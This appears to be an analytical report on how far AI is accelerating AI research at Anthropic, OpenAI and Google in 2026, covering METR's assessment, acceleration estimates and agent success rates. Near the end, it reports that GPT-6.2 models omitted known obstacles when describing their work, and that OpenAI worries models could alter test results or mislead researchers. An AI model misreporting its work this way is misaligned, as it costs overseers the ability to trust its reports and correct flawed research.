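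The company's statements in its stock-market filings changed much faster. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Anthropic had not yet designated any current model as past the threshold. It also had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

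On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single released model.

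### Why the answer changed

In February, Anthropic asked staff whether a model could replace a researcher. By August, it was using different evidence to estimate how quickly its models were improving. This addressed METR's main objection in May, since the pace of progress can double long before AI replaces anyone.

The definition and the estimate of past progress changed little between August and November. The July 2026 policy already said that Anthropic could meet the threshold by observing a doubling or by expecting one. In August the company reported what its indicators had shown so far, and in November it relied on expectations to conclude that it had met the threshold. Cotra had already reached the same conclusion on 6 November, based on METR's evidence about past progress.

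Counting expectations makes sense because a capability score can rise only after the research is done and the model is trained. A company that waits for the score will recognise a doubling months after the research that caused it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because Anthropic had redacted them.

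Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, defended those redactions in a post on 5 November, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands under the policy. A week later, Zinner had found no announcement of the company's determination outside the filing.

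Meeting the threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the plan as making models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in their development. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

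Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either step. The company had never published its original start date, and it decides for itself which work is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety research. The delay was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month.

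## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside check on Anthropic's account of its own pace, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion but can hardly check the second, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

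### What METR could see

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and records of how much the agents spent on them. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, how its training efficiency had changed, how many people it employed and which of them had produced which advances. METR's staff held about 15 interviews, which left out especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know the most about measuring this kind of acceleration, met often with METR's team and did some of the analysis.

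METR worked only from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could look at sample tasks but not rerun the tests. The benchmark scores behind its main estimate are therefore Anthropic's own measurements. METR called its information pipeline "relatively narrow", The Indian Express reports, and Anthropic denied a small number of its requests.

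METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a reason to want a report of fast progress. However, such a finding could also bring Anthropic closer to the safety threshold in its own policy.

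### How METR compares the two rates

METR's main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7 before METR added the newest models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to the added models.

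A few models can move the estimate this much because they come at the end of a short series. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year, and models released three, six and nine months after the change lie on a line rising 17 points a year. An unreleased model at 12 months scores 21 points above the starting level, four points above that line. The best-fitting line from the same starting point then rises about 19 points a year, so the factor increases from 1.7 to 1.9.

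The later models also help distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. The table shows the total gain in points under three hypothetical histories.

| History | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace of 10 points a year | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Old pace, plus one jump of 5 points in month 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Pace doubles to 20 points a year | 10 | 20 | 30 |

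The last two histories look the same after six months, roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but are five points apart by 12 months. According to Brinsa, METR considered a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump because of the newer unreleased models.

METR dates an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Comparing it with released models works only if they are dated the same way. Suppose a company releases its models two months after its staff get them, and staff now get a model that scores 19 points higher than the one released 12 months ago. If the older model is dated by its release, progress appears to be 19 points a year. But staff got the two models 14 months apart, so the true rate is about 16 points a year.

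### Why other methods give 1.1 to 2.9

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions needed to turn benchmark results into a single scale. Brinsa reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose among them.

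A simplified example shows how the same test results can imply different amounts of acceleration, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Suppose a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability, and that three models released a year apart solve 40%, 60% and 90% of the tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly across the range of difficulty, ability rises by 20 units in the first year and 30 in the second, so progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If instead most tasks are of medium difficulty and very few are extremely hard, going from 60% to 90% means crossing a wide range of difficulty that contains few tasks. If difficulty follows the logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, ability rises by 0.8 units in the first year and 1.8 in the second, so progress becomes 2.2 times as fast.

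Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories, so the choice of companies also matters. This is probably because the other laboratories sped up less than Anthropic did, which would fit the steady rise of the best public scores in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's own rate of improvement rose from about 13 points a year to about 18, after allowing for its catching up with GPT-5. This is also a factor of 1.4, but the match may be a coincidence because the two calculations use different models and tests.

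| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most METR staff on the project | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

The last row is a different kind of estimate, a judgment by METR's staff of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks than between March 2024 and October 2025. They based it on the AECI results and everything else they had seen, including material that Anthropic redacted. They did not all agree, and the range they gave matters a great deal, because a year at 1.3 times the old pace brings less than 16 months' worth of progress, while one at three times brings three years' worth.

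METR's evaluators initially expected less acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, gives their reasons. Research runs into diminishing returns, and progress depends partly on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. They changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, which makes confirmation bias less likely, but outsiders can't tell from this how good the evidence was.

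### Why METR rules out faster growth in compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could still have been adding compute. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it adds roughly the same number of points every year, which helps sustain progress. It speeds progress up only if that factor increases.

As a rough calculation, suppose that compute used to triple each year and supplied five of the 10 points Anthropic gained, while better methods supplied the other five. For compute alone to raise the total to 19 points, its share would have to grow to 14. At five points per tripling, compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year. METR had figures for training compute in many areas, and a change that large would have been hard to miss. A small contribution from faster compute growth would be harder to exclude on these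 numbers, but it couldn't explain a factor close to two.

The finding weakens one of the explanations Todd favoured in the spring, that Mythos Preview came from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic would struggle to repeat. Anthropic could still have got more out of each chip. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who wrote, in a personal capacity, that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large component of the acceleration. Such gains would be expected if researchers were finding better methods faster, whether or not AI was helping them.

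### How METR arrives at "perhaps 80%"

METR's staff estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. They called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that there was no consensus on this, and Brinsa says there was none among Anthropic's researchers.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, so AI's effect on the total pace is smaller than that figure might suggest. If Anthropic moves at twice its old pace, the increase is equal to the old pace. AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase and other causes for 0.2, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2). The table shows the same calculation for METR's lower and upper figures, and for the case in which AI explains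 only half of the increase.

| Current pace, compared with before | Pace without AI, if AI explains 80% | Pace without AI, if AI explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

The argument is partly by elimination. With faster compute growth ruled out, the remaining candidates are AI, more or better staff, and research that happened to go well. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But Anthropic's headcount was already growing two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024 and, as with compute, continued growth at the same rate would not have changed the pace much. Hiring could explain an acceleration if the company began to grow faster, or if a few of the new people were unusually productive. METR had data on headcount and individual contributions, so it could examine both possibilities.

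METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. The uplift that staff reported in Anthropic's own surveys suggests why. The figures below convert that uplift into the overall pace of progress, assuming that methods improve with the square root of labour, as Cotra estimates, and that methods and growing compute each account for half of all progress.

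| When staff answered | Reported uplift | Speed of improvement in methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The surveys aren't directly comparable, so the figures are rough. If staff judged their uplift correctly, AI would have made Anthropic only about 1.2 times as fast in November 2025. If they overestimated it, as developers often do, the effect was smaller. Better research also takes months to show up in a finished model. Yet AECI rose at an average of 1.9 times its old rate over the whole year, so something else must have contributed early on, unless the real acceleration was much smaller at first and much larger by the end.

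AI plausibly became the main cause of the acceleration during 2026. METR found interviews and surveys "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace, but they could also be consistent with a smaller effect. Anthropic redacted the analyses that might settle the matter, along with other material.

### Twelve times as productive

METR treated the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October as very weak evidence. The figure came from informal Slack polls, where people voted by adding an emoji to a post. Voting this way takes almost no effort, and people can see their colleagues' votes before adding their own.

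METR (2026) had already given little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because its own earlier research had found such answers unreliable. It is also unclear what staff mean when they claim a large uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April about the earlier claim of a fourfold uplift, suggests a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much to the company. By the same standard, a twelvefold uplift would make AI as valuable as the ability to do 12 hours of unassisted work in every hour.

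Staff may instead have estimated how long today's output would have taken by hand. That is easier to estimate, but it leaves out the time the company then spends waiting for a training run. An uplift of 12 could therefore be consistent with the company moving twice as fast, but it doesn't show that the company is doing so.

### Help for researchers, and early signs of more

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training, and METR thinks fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more. Xataka, summarising the interviews, reports that AI was not yet contributing autonomously to the most crucial parts of training.

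One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. That can improve research even if the AI never has a good idea of its own. Suppose each idea takes two days to implement, so a researcher can try 10 in 20 working days. If AI cuts the work to a quarter of a day, the researcher has time for 80. But if the laboratory has enough compute to test only 30, the researcher tries three times as many ideas instead of eight, and the added ideas are probably less promising than the first 10.

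This is AI-assisted AI research and falls well short of recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it. Still, each new model helps people build the next, which creates a loop. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends largely on what might slow it down.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as new information arrived, and that it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

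Some summaries overstated this finding. Zvi wrote that no clear bottlenecks stand in the way of full recursive self-improvement, and Lorica wrote that METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration. METR's empirical finding was about what could prevent further progress, and a company can keep making progress without accelerating further. METR's conclusion about acceleration was more cautious. It had seen neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, so it thought there was a significant risk that further progress would bring still faster acceleration, but it warned that it might have missed something important.

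### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR's summary lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, including that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. By simple division, if the company's normal pace was 25% higher than its pace in those years, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and if it was 50% higher, the factor falls to about 1.3.

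On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's earlier pace was about 13 points a year, only slightly below the 14 points of the best reasoning models from any company. This is some reassurance that the baseline isn't misleading. But the comparison doesn't cover 2023, when the best public models barely improved, so a baseline that goes back that far could still be misleading.

AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a laboratory that puts more effort into training for them will raise its score faster than its general ability. For this reason, METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and said it was less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer ones. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models did poorly on tasks needing judgement, which is a reason to take that doubt seriously. If models improve much more slowly at choosing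 the right research direction than at solving defined problems, doubling AECI's growth won't double the growth in what Anthropic can do with them.

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and a single slope fitted to a whole year would average that rise with the slower months before it. AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. METR named these possibilities but did not say whether it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high or too low.

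Finally, the assessment covers one company. The factor is 1.4 when other laboratories are included, which is a reason not to apply the result to the whole industry. That figure comes from the same index, which is built on tests Anthropic chose.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the redacted material includes estimates of how much individual stages of training had sped up, a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

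An outsider would need these parts to test the attribution to AI. With only the public version, a reader can compare AECI with other indices and argue about the slope, but can't see whether better algorithms contributed more than better data, or whether the largest advances came from teams that relied heavily on AI. Even seeing the evidence might not resolve the disagreement. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

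Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended the redactions as a trade-off, arguing that giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. He also said the details were commercially sensitive. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the arguments.

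The safety argument for redaction is strongest for specific methods. If METR had written that one change to reinforcement learning produced half of the gain, competitors would know where to look. The argument is weaker for broad quantities, such as the share of progress that came from algorithms or the uncertainty in the forecasts, although even these could help a rival decide where to invest. Commercial and safety reasons both favor withholding this information, so nobody outside the company can tell which led to a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

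Zvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that lawmakers should want to see the full report. If they saw it privately, someone other than METR could weigh the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August risk report. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Because of the redactions, METR could not give more detailed estimates of its own to show how much the public version understates it.

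### How people responded

Many critics objected to Anthropic's conduct more than to METR's estimate. The Indian Express reports that AI safety researchers and commentators called the company's approach contradictory, because it warns about dangerous AI while speeding up work towards it. The contrast was sharper because Dario Amodei had published an essay on 12 September, a month into METR's work, asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic can reply that he asked for this because progress had become so fast, and that inviting METR in helped make the problem visible.

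Brinsa criticized how little the public can see. If models help to build their successors, he argued, any oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. Shorter gaps between model generations would make late disclosure more harmful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, later thanked OpenAI for publishing data about its own training and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

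Peter Wildeford wrote that one could see progress speeding up only by counting the unreleased models. The estimates don't fully support that claim, since the factor was already about 1.7 before METR added the latest models. Lorica thought the central finding was significant despite its limits, and said it made two questions more pressing: what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

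Zvi reports that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He changed his own view only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same thing, and he was surprised that so many others, including METR's own team, were surprised. One forecast he cites, from Ryan Greenblatt, was that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is clearly too low if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, but still about right if the true acceleration is closer to METR's lower figure of 1.3.

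## OpenAI's and Google's accounts of AI in their research

OpenAI has published more data than Anthropic, and much more than Google, on what happens when its researchers hand work to agents. The agents finished far more long tasks without help in October 2026 than in March, but there is little sign that OpenAI's models are improving much faster than before.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to a "research intern"

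In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. The Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. These engineering tasks around a training run can help people finish a model sooner, but none of them requires the model to decide how to train a better one.

Aidan Clark, a vice-president at OpenAI, described using earlier models to oversee the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*.

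On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that goal the previous October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on help, so the target is easy to meet on paper. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

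By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. As eWeek points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count the same as eight hours spent solving the problem.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per OpenAI researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times the figure for May. If people work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays for each human workday. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют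 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com.

Other records suggest that much of this work is useful. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Fewer people came to several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025.

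The agents still needed supervision. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded needed a person to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### How OpenAI estimates success

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI looks at the work its researchers gave their agents. In the September report, an AI system called an agentic classifier judged whether each task had succeeded when it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI also estimated each task's length, as the time a person would have taken. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the November figures also use estimated human effort.

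The September chart left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. If the classifier found 28 successes, 52 failures and 20 unclear cases, the reported success rate would be 28 out of 80, or 35%. The true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all the unclear cases failed, to 48%, if they all succeeded.

OpenAI's November update, *The jagged frontier*, changed some of the methods and extended the series to October. OpenAI estimates that unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates vary greatly by type of work.

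| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

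The tasks an agent does worst limit how much it can do alone. Suppose a project needs an agent to build a training environment, launch a run and monitor it, and that success at each stage is independent. At the rates in the table, the agent would complete all three without help only about 8% of the time. If a person fixes the agent's mistakes in the first two stages, its work on the third becomes far more useful. OpenAI describes the work in roughly this way.

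OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole rise in success, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, if 10% of an agent's tasks are monitoring and 90% are inference code, the rates in the table give an average of about 30%. If the split becomes half and half, the average rises to 52% with the same model. The September report makes such a shift plausible, because monitoring and technical help were among the uses that had grown most since January, and agents are best at both.

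The results could also understate how much agents have improved, because researchers may trust better agents with harder problems that would take a person just as long. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same sample of tasks.

### Why Naam sees so little progress

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data much less favourably. He notes that agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From the September chart, he estimated that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and found July similar to the period as a whole. He reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes from his November analysis.

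He contrasts this with public benchmarks. A rule of thumb linking Epoch Capabilities Index scores to METR's time horizons implies that GPT-5.6 Sol should have had an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the one he found inside OpenAI.

Part of that gap probably comes from how OpenAI and METR measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 15-minute task at OpenAI could be a 2.5-hour task for METR, and most of the gap would disappear. Naam replies that the gap had grown to 33-fold by November, which is more than a tenfold difference in speed can explain.

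OpenAI's data also include requests that no agent could satisfy because the researcher was vague or a tool was broken. Naam raised his estimate to allow for this. A researcher may also step in when the agent would have finished anyway, and the task then doesn't count as an unaided success.

His conclusion depends most on the choice of 80%. For each month, the calculation below fits a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

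| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than the four months that others have estimated for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grows by less than a third in seven months. The two horizons grow at different rates in the same data because success rose much more on long tasks than on short ones.

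One would expect this if some failures have little to do with task length. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible to satisfy as written. An agent then needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which keeps the 80% horizon short even as the agent gets much better at long tasks. Such failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to remove people from the loop, since somebody has to notice the bad request, but less to a researcher who can reword it in a minute.

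The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Changing October's 35% by one percentage point moves that month's 80% horizon to 13 or 20 minutes, depending on the direction, while the 50% horizon hardly changes. So the data support Naam's claim that agents remain unreliable in real research, but not a claim that they have stopped improving at it.

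### What the agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI's spending on agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. The table values each researcher's daily use at OpenAI's customer prices, so it overstates the company's own cost if those prices include a profit.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
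| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

At October's rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of agent time in 250 working days. This spending suggests that OpenAI values the agents highly, but it is an input to research, not a result. The text the agents produce is also an input. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* reports a 124-fold rise for the typical research employee since December. Neither source reports a similar increase in the amount of research completed.

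OpenAI came closer to measuring value in a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Taken literally, the second answer means that a team with agents and 60% of its people would get as much done as the full team without agents. Agents would then multiply each person's output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, far below the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The question is close to the demanding test that Redwood Research proposed for such claims. People seem to give much smaller numbers when they think about what they would give up than when they estimate how much faster they are.

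If labour and compute contribute equally to finding better methods, as in Cotra's calculation, the headcount answer implies that agents make this part of the work 1.3 times as fast, and the compute answer implies 1.2 times. If growth in training compute supplies the other half of progress at its old pace, overall progress would be only 10% to 15% faster. The true effect could be larger, because staff may refuse to give up colleagues for reasons other than output, and losing 40% of a team for three months would also mean losing what those people know.

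They were less willing to give up compute than to give up colleagues, which fits other evidence that compute is scarce at OpenAI. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the share of chips doing reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the decline.

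The survey figures also fit OpenAI's overall rate of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. That is about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024. The two rates come from different versions of the index, so even this small difference may not be real.

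METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at 1.9, perhaps partly because Anthropic was catching up. Zvi notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now almost level on Epoch's index. OpenAI had less catching up to do, which may be why its trend looks steadier.

### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked researchers where the most important ideas behind its recent models came from. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. Models helped implement those ideas.

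The answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

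If those recollections are right, AI has begun to contribute to the part of research where it did worst in earlier tests. But they come from only a few people, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether an idea from a long conversation came from the researcher or the AI. A suggestion can also speed up research without being original, as when an agent suggests a known technique that the researcher had forgotten. This resembles the skilful combination of known methods that Jaffe and Sherburn found in TasteVal.

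Researchers thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One said they had no confidence that this advantage would last. Others complained of "AI slop" that needed close checking before they could use it at a larger scale. TechRadar reports that agents cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one, but that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

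### Why GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. A sign of that would be either an agent better than any human research scientist or a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

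OpenAI's two thresholds are far apart. If giving every researcher an extra engineer counted as doubling the research staff, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast by the calculation above. A laboratory could therefore reach High with almost no visible change in its rate of progress, while the second route to Critical requires a fivefold increase. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, lies between them, so a claim by Anthropic to have met its threshold is not equivalent to a claim by OpenAI that a model is at High.

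In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper companion, had not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released. Zvi quotes the five tests that the system card describes:

- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output
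- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy (NanoGPT)
- improving a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute
- training a model for a machine-learning competition and scoring it on data it has not seen

Zvi calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump". But as with Anthropic's speed test, such a gain doesn't fully carry over to a frontier model. All five tests have clear criteria for success, and none requires the model to choose a research question. Zvi thinks the tests are insufficient on their own but good enough when combined with experience of using the model internally.

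Some of that experience may come from a poll reported by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The question closely follows the definition of High. However, the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own company's product. An agent that can start at once and run in many copies may also be more convenient than a human engineer without getting more research done.

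OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Zvi finds the gap between them on OpenAI's version of the ECI very small too. An engineer might therefore notice little difference between the two models, even though OpenAI places them on opposite sides of its self-improvement threshold. Astra's advantage probably lies less in ordinary coding than in work closer to model training, though a yes-or-no threshold can also separate two nearly equal models.

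At this level, OpenAI mainly worries that a model could corrupt the research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The system card also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Such omissions would be a problem for measurement as well as safety, because a classifier or busy researcher relying on the agent's own account can count flawed work as a success.

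### Google's account

Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code. As with Anthropic's 80%, the share alone doesn't show whether engineers get more done. When it released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, Google DeepMind published a more informative figure, a chart of success by task length similar to OpenAI's. Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. It covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

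Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists some of the model's work at Google. The model found memory savings in data-centre monitoring that freed more than 300 tebibytes, and it helped cut the resources a quantum algorithm needs by 40% compared with a published baseline. Agents are also helping to translate large programs into Rust, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. Those projects are longer than Bun's code, and translating them probably suits agents for the same reasons.

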